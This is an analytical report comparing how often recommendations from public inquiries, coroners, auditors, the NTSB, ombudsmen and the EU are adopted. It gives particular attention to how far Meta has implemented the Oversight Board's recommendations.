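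Parliament's select committees could follow up inquiries after they close, but they rarely have. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that committees had fully followed up only 6 of the 68 inquiries set up since 1990 (Kirkaldy, 2017, *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government*). A year later the National Audit Office found that the government had accepted about 45% of the recommendations from a sample of inquiries. Rutter (2018), in *NAO*, adds that some departments could not prove they had taken any specific action in response to an inquiry.

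The best-known implementation figure comes from another inquiry, in which Lady Justice Thirlwall is examining events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked before her convictions for murdering babies. At the launch, Thirlwall said she wanted to know what earlier healthcare inquiries had recommended and what difference it had made. Her legal team reviewed 30 of them and compiled a table, which was announced in Thirlwall Inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*. The Independent's *Politicians and NHS criticised as they fail to carry out actions urged* counted 302 recommendations adopted out of more than 1,400, or at most 22%. No recommendation from a key inquiry into the broadcaster Jimmy Savile's abuse of hospital patients had been adopted almost ten years after it reported.

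People quote this figure in two ways that mean different things. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* says that just one in five recommendations were ever fully implemented. In an article for Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, the same group says that researchers could find evidence of implementation for only about 300. The second version is safer because some hospitals may have changed their practice decades ago without leaving a record that a lawyer could find in 2023. That makes 22% closer to a verified rate than to a true adoption rate. The figure also covers only healthcare. Still, for the true rate to reach 65%, more than half of the recommendations with no evidence of implementation would have to have been adopted.

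### The government's reply and the new trackers

In September 2024 the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee called any failure to implement accepted recommendations "inexcusable". UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) gives two of the examples the committee heard. The later deaths at hospitals in Mid-Staffordshire might have been less likely if the NHS had carried out the recommendations of the 2001 inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The 2017 Grenfell Tower fire might never have happened if the authorities had made the changes recommended in 2013 by the inquest into an earlier fire at Lakanal House. Nobody can test either claim, but they explain why the committee cared about follow-up.

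The committee proposed a new joint committee of both Houses to monitor accepted recommendations, take evidence from ministers and publish a tracker, perhaps with traffic-light grades. The government replied in February 2025 that this was a matter for Parliament. The committee could not pursue the proposal because it too had ceased to exist when it published its report.

An earlier Lords committee had already had this experience. In 2014 it made 33 recommendations for improving inquiries, of which the government accepted 19, some only in part. Ten years later none of the 19 had been implemented, according to International Bar Association's *UK parliament report stresses need to implement public inquiry recommendations*. The 2024 committee put 26 of the 33 to the government again:

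| Government's answer in 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 |
| Partly accepted | 1 |
| Already implemented | 2 |
| Under consideration | 8 |
| Refused | 6 |

According to the committee, the government had committed in 2014 to at least three of the eight recommendations now "under consideration". The government can also call a recommendation "accepted" while committing to little. One of the nine accepted recommendations would make ministers accountable to Parliament for their decisions about inquiries. The government again replied that this was a matter for Parliament, though it would publish some guidance. Several of the other accepted recommendations also depended on that guidance. In March 2026 a minister told the Lords that the inquiry handbook would appear "in due course" (Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026)).

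The government has made more progress on transparency. In July 2025 it launched a public tracker that lists each recommendation, the official response and any progress (UK Government, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). The tracker began with the inquiries into infected blood and the Grenfell fire. The Cabinet Office added the Covid inquiry that November and two more in October 2026, including the Angiolini Inquiry (Cabinet Office, *Angiolini Inquiry recommendations*, 2026). This is an improvement, but the tracker covers only recommendations made since 2024, so it excludes the 1,400 in the Thirlwall table. The government also writes the progress updates itself.

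Parliament has moved more slowly. The Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, saw difficulties in creating a dedicated committee, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025). The job is going instead to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which also oversees the ombudsman, among other duties. In a December 2025 letter, two ministers conceded that "too often inquiry recommendations have been made and accepted, but not implemented", according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP* (2025).

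In September 2026 the Covid bereaved families started their own tracker. They judged 11 of the inquiry's first 36 recommendations to be on track, 13 to have made moderate progress and 6 to have made little. The government had rejected the other 6. Counting every recommendation in progress, as the Oversight Board does with Meta, would give a rate of 83% (30 of 36), but the families stress that 19 lack full commitments or necessary action. As campaigners, they have a reason to grade harshly, and the Cabinet Office has a reason to grade kindly. Both now publish their assessments, so anyone can compare them item by item. This wasn't possible for most earlier inquiries.

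### Coroners' warnings

Coroners investigate sudden, violent and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk that other people will die in the same way, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could reduce that risk. Coroners issued 713 of these reports in 2024, up 25% on the year before, according to Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports*.

The Judiciary of England and Wales' *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2026) explains that recipients of a coroner's report must say within 56 days what they have done, what they will do and when, or why they propose to do nothing. But coroners may only raise concerns, not recommend specific actions, so there is often no requested change to check the reply against. If a coroner writes that a hospital's handovers are unsafe, almost any new handover policy is arguably a response.

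Many recipients don't appear to reply. Researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) created the Preventable Deaths Tracker partly because nobody was adequately monitoring the duty to reply. Georgia Richards, who runs the tracker, reported on ambulance services in its *Deaths in the NHS* (2024). Two academic studies looked at deaths linked to particular drugs: *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, which covers 219 deaths, and *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises the work of Baker and colleagues (2023), who examined 214 reports on mental health deaths.

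| Subject of the reports | Recipients | Share with a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, 2010–2020 | Local authorities | 66% |
| Mental health, 2010–2020 | NHS trusts | 47% |
| Anticoagulants | NHS bodies (118 reports received) | 51%, of which 38 points on time |
| Anticoagulants | Government bodies (17) | 29% |
| Anticoagulants | Professional bodies and regulators (21) | 19% |
| Opioids, 2013–2022 | All recipients | Under half |
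| Ambulance services, to 2024 | South East Coast and Yorkshire | 67% |
| Ambulance services, to 2024 | London | 35% |

These are minimum figures, because researchers mostly see only the replies that appear online. The judiciary may decline to publish a reply that challenges the coroner's decision, and some replies may have gone missing. The low rate for national bodies is still worrying, because a change to a national guideline could reach every hospital rather than just one. In the anticoagulant study, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, had answered two of eight reports.

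Since 2025 the Chief Coroner has published the names of organisations that fail to respond, updating the list every six months. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) calls this "name and shame". Publishing the names may well have produced more replies since most of the studies in the table collected their data. The list can't show how many, because an organisation's entry disappears once it responds (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*).

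There is much less evidence on whether a reply leads to action. Baker and colleagues read 210 replies and found three recurring kinds of evasion. Some organisations sent generic answers that ignored the coroner's concerns, some cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, and some blamed somebody else. The study doesn't establish what the organisations then did, and a hospital could send a poor letter and still fix the problem. In *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths*, Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) reviewed published analyses of the mental health reports and noted that there is little evidence that the system works. So coroners' reports in England and Wales have no adoption rate to compare with the NTSB's 82%. The closest available figure is the reply rate, which is often around half.

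### Australia's 339 recommendations on deaths in custody

Even when someone counts how many recommendations were adopted, the result can be hard to interpret. Australia's Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody investigated 99 deaths in prisons, police cells and juvenile detention during the 1980s. It reported in 1991 that Aboriginal people in custody died at no higher rate than other people in custody, and that so many died because the authorities locked them up much more often. Its 339 recommendations therefore covered policing, sentencing, housing, education and land as well as cell design and medical checks. It addressed many of them to several governments, because the states and territories run most police forces and prisons.

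The federal government later commissioned the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics to find out how many had been implemented. Its review, published in October 2018, gave these results:

| Deloitte's rating | Share of the 339 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 64% | 64% |
| Mostly implemented | 14% | 78% |
| Partly implemented | 16% | 94% |
| Not implemented | 6% | 100% |

On these figures, governments had done most of what the commission asked. Two months later, a group of academics led by Kirrily Jordan, Thalia Anthony and others argued in a joint response, published through the Australian National University, that the review misrepresented what governments had done and could mislead policymakers. Deloitte had relied largely on governments' own accounts, and had mostly checked whether a government had adopted a policy or programme, without establishing what then happened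 in police stations and prisons.

For example, the commission asked governments to pass laws enforcing the principle that courts should imprison people only as a last resort. A parliament can pass such a law quickly, and a reviewer working from documents could then fairly mark the recommendation as implemented. But Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people rose from about 14% of Australia's prisoners in 1991 to about 28% in 2018. Regardless of the laws, imprisonment had not become a last resort in the sense the commission intended.

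In Deloitte's defence, its task was to assess implementation, and imprisonment rates also depend on crime, bail laws and sentencing policies that governments introduced long after 1991. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that a government ignored a particular recommendation. Some of the safety measures may also have saved lives even as the number of prisoners rose.

The academics are nonetheless more persuasive about how to interpret the 78%. It is a reasonable estimate of how many recommendations led to some substantial official action, provided the governments described their actions accurately. But the rate is unverified, because the governments being assessed supplied much of the evidence. A more convincing review would have visited police stations and prisons to check whether staff followed a random sample of perhaps 40 recommendations. A sample that small would have had a wide margin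 of error, but the review would have measured what staff did.

### The bias in comparing published rates

The bodies that publish adoption rates are not representative of advisory bodies as a whole. To publish a rate, a body must track its recommendations, and those that do tend to have permanent staff, a continuing relationship with the recipient and often a legal duty to report. Inquiries have none of these after they close.

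Suppose that half of all recommendations come from bodies that publish adoption rates, and that the published average is 80%. The overall rate would be 40% if recipients adopted none of the other half, and 90% if they adopted all of it. If they adopted the other half at the low rate of the healthcare inquiries in the Thirlwall table, the overall rate would be about 51%. In general, when a share *f* of all recommendations comes from bodies that publish rates, and recipients adopt those at a rate *r*, the overall rate can be anywhere between *fr* and *fr* + (1 − *f*).

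Bodies may also avoid calculating or publishing their adoption rate when they expect it to be embarrassing. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the special inspector general for the US bank bailout published its own low rate.

Surveys don't necessarily solve the problem. In Victoria, where recipients have a duty to reply to coroners' recommendations, *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety* asked 153 organisations what they had done with the recommendations they received. Only 90 took part, covering 164 recommendations. The other 63 may have been busy, but organisations that had ignored the coroner would also have had a reason not to take part.

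None of this shows that tracking would raise the adoption rate for inquiries to 80%. Tracking may make recipients more likely to act, but inquiries also recommend things that are harder to do. An inquiry into decades of hospital abuse may recommend changing the culture of the whole NHS, while a typical recommendation from the health ombudsman is for an apology or £700. The gap between about 22% and 99.7% reflects how hard the advice is to follow, how good the records are and how willing recipients are to act, and the available figures can't separate these factors. Still, for a new adviser that has no tracker and asks for expensive changes, the inquiries are probably a closer precedent than the ombudsman.

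## Meta's record on Oversight Board recommendations, set beside the others

The Oversight Board tracks its recommendations after making them, unlike a public inquiry, so there is much better evidence about Meta than about the hospitals that past inquiries criticised. Meta and the Board publish headline rates ranging from 60% to 80%, but none of these is the share of recommendations that Meta has carried out. In August 2025 that share was between 34% and 49%, depending on how far one trusts Meta's own account.

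### The competing headlines

The highest figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where the company says it has committed to implement, or to explore implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The equivalent figure about six months earlier was 81% of 309, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*.

Exploring a recommendation commits Meta to very little. Meta answered 17 recommendations between July and December 2025. On its public list of 7 August 2026, Meta still described ten of them as "Assessing Feasibility", eight months to a year after its first reply, and had marked only four as complete. By the formula that seems to lie behind the 80%, Meta's rate for this batch is 94% (16 of 17), the one exception being something Meta says it already does. (The list may lag a little, because Meta reports on its progress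 only twice a year.)

Meta also seems to classify some of its replies more generously than the Board does, probably by counting as commitments some that the Board thinks answered a different question. At an 80% rate, Meta has refused or says it already follows about 65 recommendations. In August 2025 the Board, working from a slightly smaller total, put 72 in its categories for declined, omitted or reframed requests alone.

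In its annual report of August 2025, the Oversight Board put Meta's implementation rate at 74% of its recommendations, counting work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. That December, the Board wrote in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. This wording is much too strong. Even if Meta had done everything it had reported as done, it would have had to finish more than 80 further recommendations in under four months for the claim to be true. The 75% is almost certainly the same broad measure as the 74%, with the words "or in progress" left out.

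The third figure is 60%, for recommendations "implemented or in progress". The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), still showed it in September 2026, next to a total of "250+" recommendations. The figure looks old. The changes in the latest annual report imply that the previous year's total was 261, of which Meta had verifiably implemented or was working on 156, or 60%. The home page therefore uses a stricter formula than the annual report, leaving out anything Meta reported without evidence. The same formula gives 62% for August 2025.

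### Recalculating from the Board's table

The Oversight Board's annual report breaks down the Board's recommendations by status as of 18 August 2025. It appears to be the latest such summary, although the Board also updates an online tracker.

| Status | Recommendations | Share | Change since the previous annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% | +15 |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% | +17 |
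| In progress | 89 | 28% | +8 |
| Reported as implemented or already done, without published evidence | 47 | 15% | +5 |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% | −3 |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | +2 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | +10 |
| Total | 315 | 100% | +54 |

The broad rate is 77% (243 of 315), the closed-case rate is 68% (154 of 226) and the verified rate is 34% (107 of 315). If partial implementation doesn't count, the verified rate falls to 19%.

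The 77% does not match the headline figure of 74% in the same report. The report's text gives a total of 317 recommendations, two more than the table, but dividing by 317 still gives 77%. To get 74%, the Board must have counted about eight fewer successes. It may have calculated the headline figure on a different date, or left out a few items without saying why. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion about Meta.

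Shiffman and colleagues published a similar table for December 2023, so it is possible to see what changed over the next 20 months:

| Rate | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 79% | 77% |
| Closed-case | 70% | 68% |
| Verified, full or partial | 27% | 34% |
| Verified, full only | 17% | 19% |

The rise in verified changes, which the Board describes as a continuing upward trend, mainly reflects Meta getting better at supplying evidence. The share of all recommendations that Meta said it had finished rose only three points, from 46% to 49%, while the share with published proof rose seven points. The broad and closed-case rates fell slightly. Most of the gain in full or partial verification came from partial cases, where Meta may have left out something the Board thought important.

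The "omitted or reframed" category grew from 16 to 26 between the last two annual reports, faster than any other category. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Shiffman and colleagues that fewer of Meta's replies were failing to address the point of the recommendation. However, the numbers are small, and the Board may have reclassified older cases after Meta's later updates made clear what it was going to do.

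Meta has carried out recommendations about its written rules more often than other kinds. Of the recommendations that were either verified or still in progress in December 2023, Meta had verifiably carried out about 60% of those asking for a rule change, about 40% of those asking it to publish more information, and only a third of those asking for changes to enforcement. Enforcement includes how software or reviewers pick out posts. Shiffman and colleagues explain that enforcement changes depend on several complicated systems and have to wait for a place in Meta's product plans. Enforcement is also what users notice, since a better rule does little for someone if the software still removes their post.

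### The answers Meta gave in 2026

By 7 August 2026, Meta had answered another 24 recommendations:

| Meta's answer | Recommendations | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing fully | 4 | 1 |
| Implementing in part | 11 | 2 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 | 0 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 | Not applicable |
| No further action | 2 | Not applicable |

Outright refusals are rare. Meta refused to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content or to explain how it weighs the factors that can keep a rule-breaking post up because it is newsworthy. Both requests were about the company's rules, so difficulty of implementation can't fully explain the refusals. Meta agreed in full to check whether the data used to train its hate speech systems include enough examples of emojis, and to watch for hateful emojis around events such as the football World Cup.

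The most common answer by far was "in part", given in 11 of the 15 acceptances. Meta defines this as agreeing with the overall aim and doing some work related to the Board's guidance, which could mean doing most of what the Board wanted or very little of it. For example, the Board asked Meta to attach visible, industry-standard information about a post's origin wherever it is available, so that users can recognise AI-generated content. A partial version might cover most such posts or only the few formats that were easiest to label.

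It will take some years to see what these answers lead to. Meta had completed 3 of the 24 by August, but it had given some of the answers on the day of that count. Its first replies also often lack a timetable, which is why 53% of them got the middle of three grades in the December 2023 assessment by Shiffman and colleagues.

### An unmet test marked complete

Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to study public posts on its platforms, with the Meta Content Library. In a decision on posts containing the slogan "From the River to the Sea", the Board recommended that Meta make sure the new tool was a suitable replacement, with at least the same functions and access to data.

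The Board said it would consider the recommendation implemented when at least 75% of a representative sample of the library's users said in a survey that they could reasonably continue, reproduce or begin public-interest research with it. The Board wanted the first results by the end of March 2025.

Meta marked this recommendation complete in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025. It described its regular contact with users, some types of data it had added partly because of their comments, and a public log of changes to the tool. It did not mention the survey, and it said it would provide no further updates.

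Meta did at least call this partial implementation, and the additions may have made the library much more useful. But the Board had asked whether researchers could do their work, and a list of new features doesn't show whether they could. A survey would have cost Meta very little. The company may have expected an embarrassing result, or may never have got round to it, but outsiders can't tell from the update.

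Meta handled a companion recommendation the same way. The Board wanted Meta to admit former CrowdTangle users to the new library within three weeks of their applying. As proof, it asked for a list of those users and for figures showing that at least 75% of them had waited three weeks or less. Meta refused to provide the list, citing privacy. That is a fair reason to withhold names, but Meta could still have published the waiting times without them. Instead, it pointed to a new application portal and a guide with approximate review periods, and marked the recommendation complete.

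In its advice on Covid-19 misinformation, the Board also asked Meta to report government requests to review health misinformation in a separate section of its regular enforcement report. Meta cited its existing reports and case studies, acknowledged that it does not highlight every such request, and closed the recommendation as complete without adding the section.

Meta marks a recommendation "complete" on its list when it has done what it promised in its reply, so all three cases fit its own definition. But this lets the company narrow a recommendation, carry out the narrower version and then stop reporting. Such items raise the broad and closed-case rates, which rely on Meta's account, but they should not raise the verified rate unless the Board finds evidence that Meta did at least a central part of what the Board asked for.

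Across the appendix, Meta marked 21 of 89 items (24%) complete. This looks faster than the pace of the US departments that finished 18% of GAO's priority items in roughly a year, but GAO's staff checked those items and did not count partial implementation.

### The institutions side by side

The table groups the published figures by kind of rate.

| Adviser and recipient | Kind of rate | Period | Who judges | Figure |
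|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed cases** | | | | |
| Oversight Board to Meta | Closed-case | 2021 to August 2025 | The Board, partly on Meta's word | 68% |
| NTSB to all recipients | Closed-case | Since 1967 | NTSB | 82% |
| NTSB to the FAA | Closed-case | 2025 | NTSB | 60% |
| GAO and inspector general to HHS | Closed-case, items over a year old | Fiscal year 2025 | The auditors, as reported by HHS | 86–88% |
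| PHSO to British public bodies | Closed-case | 2024–25 | PHSO | 99.7% |
| **All recommendations issued** | | | | |
| Oversight Board to Meta | Broad | 2021 to August 2025 | The Board, partly on Meta's word | 77% |
| Oversight Board to Meta | Verified, full or partial | 2021 to August 2025 | The Board | 34% |
| Oversight Board to Meta | Verified, full only | 2021 to August 2025 | The Board | 19% |
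| GAO to federal agencies | Cohort, five years, full only | Issued in fiscal year 2020 | GAO | 77% |
| GAO to the Defense Department | Verified, full only | Issued 2014–2017 | GAO | 41% |
| British healthcare inquiries | Close to verified | 30 inquiries over about 30 years | The Thirlwall Inquiry's lawyers | At most 22% |
| Australian commission on deaths in custody | Fully or mostly implemented | 1991 to 2018 | Deloitte, largely from governments' accounts | 78% |
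| **Replies and deadlines** | | | | |
| European Ombudsman, all proposals | Accepted | Cases closed in 2024 | The ombudsman | 72% |
| European Ombudsman, formal recommendations | Accepted | Cases closed in 2019 | The ombudsman | 40% |
| Welsh ombudsman | Complied in line with target | 2025–26 | The ombudsman | 69% |

Inspectors general as a group and coroners in England and Wales are missing because nobody publishes an overall adoption rate for either.

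The two 77% figures are the easiest to confuse. GAO's figure counts only changes that agencies had completed and GAO staff had checked within five years. The Oversight Board's figure includes 89 recommendations that Meta was still working on and 47 for which it had published no evidence. The figures therefore do not show that Meta follows advice as reliably as the US government does.

PHSO's 99.7% is a poor comparison for Meta too, because it mostly reflects small requests agreed in advance, while the Board publishes its recommendations before Meta has agreed to them and often asks for changes that affect millions of users. The Australian figure is also hard to use, since it is unverified and the review came 27 years after the advice.

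The NTSB's closed-case rate can be compared with Meta's after some adjustment. The NTSB leaves a recommendation out of its rate if the recipient was already complying, and it decides for itself whether a recipient has done enough. The Board's 47 unevidenced items mix work that Meta says it already did with changes it says it made, and the published table doesn't separate the two. The result depends on what one does with them:

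| Treatment of Meta's closed cases | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the 47 unevidenced items | 154 ÷ 226 | 68% |
| Leave them out | 107 ÷ 179 | 60% |
| Count them as not adopted | 107 ÷ 226 | 47% |
| Leave them out and count partial cases as not adopted | 60 ÷ 179 | 34% |

The second row is probably closest to the NTSB's method. The last row is too strict, because the NTSB accepts a different action that meets the same objective, and some, but probably not all, of the Board's partial cases might qualify. A fair figure for Meta is therefore probably somewhat below 60%, compared with 82% for all NTSB recipients and 60% for the FAA in 2025.

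The Defense Department is the best match for Meta among the agencies GAO reviews, because both sets of figures are snapshots that include open recommendations. Defense had fully implemented 41%, compared with 19% for Meta. Counting all 47 of Meta's unevidenced items as fully implemented would raise its rate only to 34%. Defense also has one of the lowest rates among the large departments that GAO reviews.

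Meta's recommendations might be newer than GAO's, but age seems unlikely to explain the whole gap in implementation rates. The Board had already made 191 recommendations by early April 2023, according to Social Media Today, so about three-fifths of the August 2025 total were more than two years old. Even if every fully verified change came from those 191, the most generous assumption, Meta's rate for them would be 31%, or 56% with the unevidenced items added. Agencies had implemented 70% of GAO's 2020 recommendations after four years, though some of the 191 had had less time than that.

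The European Ombudsman's figures measure acceptance, so they are comparable to Meta's replies to the Oversight Board. Meta accepted, in full or in part, 15 of the 24 recommendations it answered in 2026 (63%), while EU institutions accepted 72% of the ombudsman's proposals. Two more acceptances would have raised Meta's rate to 71%.

### Whether Meta's record is ordinary or weak

One reason to call Meta's record ordinary is that the FAA, which is legally required to respond to the NTSB, satisfied it in only 9 of the 15 cases closed in 2025 (60%). Even that rate is higher than it would otherwise be, because the NTSB tends to keep refused recommendations open. At the end of 2025, 60 open recommendations to the FAA had an unacceptable response. If the NTSB had given up on ten of them and closed them, the FAA's rate would have been 36% (9 of 25). Meta's refusals, by contrast, generally count as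 closed as soon as it announces that it will take no further action.

The Board also has less power than GAO to check whether its recommendations were carried out, because it has to negotiate for Meta's data. After a case about abortion posts, the Board asked Meta for data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. In its five-year review, the Board complained that Meta had not provided the data. Some of the 47 items without evidence are probably real changes that a body with GAO's access could have confirmed.

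Some of Meta's changes affect many people. Since early 2025, users who break a less serious rule for the first time have been able to avoid an account penalty by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people began the exercise in three months, and more than 80% of them finished it. The Oversight Board traces this option to its first policy advisory opinion. The Board also persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that use the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", about people Meta classes as dangerous. Widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. This is decent evidence that the new rule had an effect, though the Board had no comparison group, and the wars in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

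Other social media companies set a low standard for comparison. The Board noted in the same five-year review that none of them has submitted to it or set up an equivalent. A newer body, Appeals Centre Europe, settles disputes between users and platforms in the European Union. Its decisions are not binding, and it is still pressing platforms to say consistently whether they have carried them out, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta has answered the Board's recommendations for more than five years, and most of its answers are public.

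This is a reasonable defence of Meta's willingness to take part, but a less persuasive defence of how much it implements, because Meta can adopt recommendations more easily than the FAA can. The FAA has to go through federal rulemaking, while Meta can rewrite its content rules whenever its managers decide to. Changes to its software take time and money, but many of the Board's requests are only for clearer wording or for information Meta already has. Meta should therefore have a higher adoption rate than a regulator, but its rate is at best about the same.

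Meta can also move quickly when it wants to. In January 2025 it changed its rules on hateful conduct and announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. The Board said in April that Meta had acted "hastily", Dawn reported. The Board recommended that Meta keep comparing the speed and accuracy of the notes with those of professional fact-checkers. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether that was feasible. The Board also asked Meta to identify how the new hateful conduct rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people, and to report on its progress every six months. Meta said in June 2025 that it would assess the feasibility, and its list still showed that response almost 14 months later.

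Meta's record is somewhat weak. It adopts a smaller share of recommendations than GAO's recipients do, even after generous allowances for missing evidence and the age of the recommendations, and it faces fewer legal obstacles to acting. Still, Meta does not ignore the Board. It has verifiably carried out about a third of the Board's recommendations at least in part, and the true figure is probably closer to half.

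Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a Brussels campaign group, told Dawn that moderation on Meta's platforms had "rather gotten worse" since the Board began its work. He could be right even if Meta had adopted every recommendation, because an adoption rate covers only what the Board asked for, and the two big changes of January 2025 were Meta's own idea. Meta did ask for the Board's advice before extending Community Notes beyond the United States, and in June 2026 it agreed to follow part of that advice.

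## Why recipients follow some recommendations and not others

Meta faces fewer legal obstacles than the FAA but adopts no larger a share of the advice it gets, so legal freedom can't be the main reason recipients act. Researchers and oversight bodies have suggested seven other causes: a duty to reply, persistent tracking, pressure from someone with power, low cost, clear wording, agreement with the aim, and public attention after a disaster. Most of these probably help sometimes. The evidence is strongest for firm wording and for requests that fit what the recipient already does, and it is surprisingly thin for the duty to reply.

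### A duty to reply

If an organisation has to answer a recommendation, someone there must read it, make a decision and write down reasons that other people can challenge. A public answer also lets the adviser spot a misunderstanding. In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta for a report on how it had enforced its rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. Meta promised to look for ways to describe its work against Covid-19 misinformation, a narrower subject. Shiffman and colleagues recount that the two sides later cleared up the misunderstanding in conversation. Without a published answer, the Board might have taken much longer to notice it.

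The NTSB's figures are less encouraging about the effect of a duty to reply. Unlike private recipients, the FAA's parent department is legally required to reply, yet in 2025 the FAA's closed-case rate was 60%, compared with 94% for recipients outside the federal transport agencies. The FAA also gets many of the hardest requests, so the gap doesn't show that a duty to reply is useless.

Two recommendations from 2016 allow a fairer comparison because they made the same requests of different recipients. The NTSB asked the FAA and three organisations that provide air traffic control under contract to teach controllers about recent midair collisions and to brief staff on the controllers' errors. The contractors satisfied the board and the FAA did not, according to *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025), a study of all 187 aviation recommendations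 the board issued from 2015 to 2019. The contractors probably had far fewer people to brief. But the requests were fairly cheap to meet, and the FAA fell short even though it was the only recipient legally required to respond.

Recipients can also ignore a duty to reply, as many seem to do with coroners' reports. The duty gives outsiders useful information, but there is little evidence that it increases adoption.

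### Tracking and repetition

Organisations forget recommendations, especially when staff leave, and a public list makes forgetting harder. Put's *The Impact of Performance Auditing* identifies nine groups of factors from 31 studies of government audits dating from 1980 to 2017, and follow-up is one of them. The other eight are a constructive relationship with the auditor, the quality of the report, the audited body's willingness, the timing of other reforms, chance events such as a change of management, pressure from the media, pressure from civil society, and pressure from parliament.

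The NTSB has had mixed results from repeating its requests. In 2016 it made two requests about flight data recorders on charter aircraft and a third for charter operators to have formal safety management systems. By Roggow's count, the NTSB had repeated the third request seven times before closing it in August 2024, after the FAA issued a rule. It had repeated the other two almost as often, but in January 2025 both were still open with an unacceptable response. The board tracked all three, so tracking can't explain the difference.

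Adoption rates are a poor guide to whether repeating a recommendation works. The NTSB mostly repeats recommendations that recipients have failed to carry out, so a simple comparison of repeated and unrepeated recommendations would make repetition look harmful.

From 1990 to 2023 the NTSB also published a Most Wanted List of unresolved safety problems, some of which stayed on it for years. It has since dropped the list and now highlights a few successes each month. If adoption slows, that will be some evidence that the list worked, but recommendations take so long to close that a slowdown may not be visible for years. GAO's experience suggests that the effect of such lists may be modest, since its four-year adoption rate did not rise after Congress in 2019 made agencies publish lists of their neglected recommendations.

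### Someone with power behind the adviser

An adviser that can't enforce its recommendations may be able to rely on others who can put pressure on the recipient. A legislature can write a recommendation into law, a regulator can make it a condition of a licence, a court can order a new decision, an insurer can raise premiums, and newspapers can embarrass the people in charge.

Put describes a study in which audited bodies that agreed with the auditors made changes whether or not parliament debated the report, while those that disagreed resisted unless parliament pressed them. If this is generally true, outside power matters mainly for the recommendations that recipients dislike. The 25-hour cockpit recorders fit this pattern, because Congress had to require them on existing airliners after the FAA resisted.

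Parliamentary interest can also backfire. Keulen's *Boost the Impact of Your Performance Audits* reports on a survey about audits at Dutch ministries between 2018 and 2021. Officials said that members of parliament sometimes sped up the work, but sometimes created more red tape or left a ministry so confused about what parliament wanted that it was paralysed.

The European Union has tried adding legal force and money to the economic policy recommendations it sends its member countries every year. Bruegel's *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations* (2024) notes that countries followed these no more often than recommendations from the OECD, which has no comparable power over them. In 2011 the EU introduced a stronger procedure for dealing with economic imbalances, but a column on VoxEU argued that a stronger legal framework was not enough. Financial markets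 may have had more influence. Before the pandemic, countries adopted more of the advice when markets put pressure on them, and less when the pressure eased.

In 2021 the EU made its pandemic recovery money conditional on countries addressing all or a significant part of the problems named in the recommendations they had received. Adoption hardly rose in difficult areas such as taxation, governance and the labour market. On Bruegel's scale, where 0.5 means partial progress, the 2019 and 2020 recommendations scored just over 0.5 on business and labour policy by 2024, and below 0.5 in the other main areas.

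This is good evidence that attaching money to advice isn't enough to get it followed. It is weaker evidence that money has no effect, because the European Commission gave every country's plan the top grade for addressing the recommendations, so no country lost money at that stage for submitting a weak plan. The EU's auditors criticised the Commission's assessments. A third party's power probably has little effect if recipients don't expect it to be used.

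### Cost and who bears it

Recipients should be more reluctant to adopt expensive recommendations, particularly if they have to pay and someone else benefits. The EU's advice for 2021 fits this explanation. It sent 26 countries four similar requests, which Bruegel scored on the same scale:

| Request | Average score in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Keep supporting the economy, or use EU money for extra investment | 0.83 |
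| Return to prudent budgets when conditions allow | 0.67 |
| Increase investment to boost growth | 0.59 |
| Reform public finances, including health and social protection | 0.39 |

The fourth request was the hardest and scored lowest. But the first was also something governments wanted to do anyway, since they were already spending heavily to get through the pandemic. The scores can't show how much of the difference came from difficulty and how much from what governments already wanted.

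The NTSB's aviation recommendations fit the explanation less well. Nobody has estimated what each would cost, but Roggow sorted them by subject. Redesigning equipment is usually more expensive than changing a training course, yet recommendations about equipment did better:

| Subject | NTSB satisfied with the response | NTSB not satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people interact with equipment | 28 | 7 | 80% |
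| Procedures | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| Management, staffing or regulation | 71 | 29 | 71% |
| Training | 22 | 13 | 63% |
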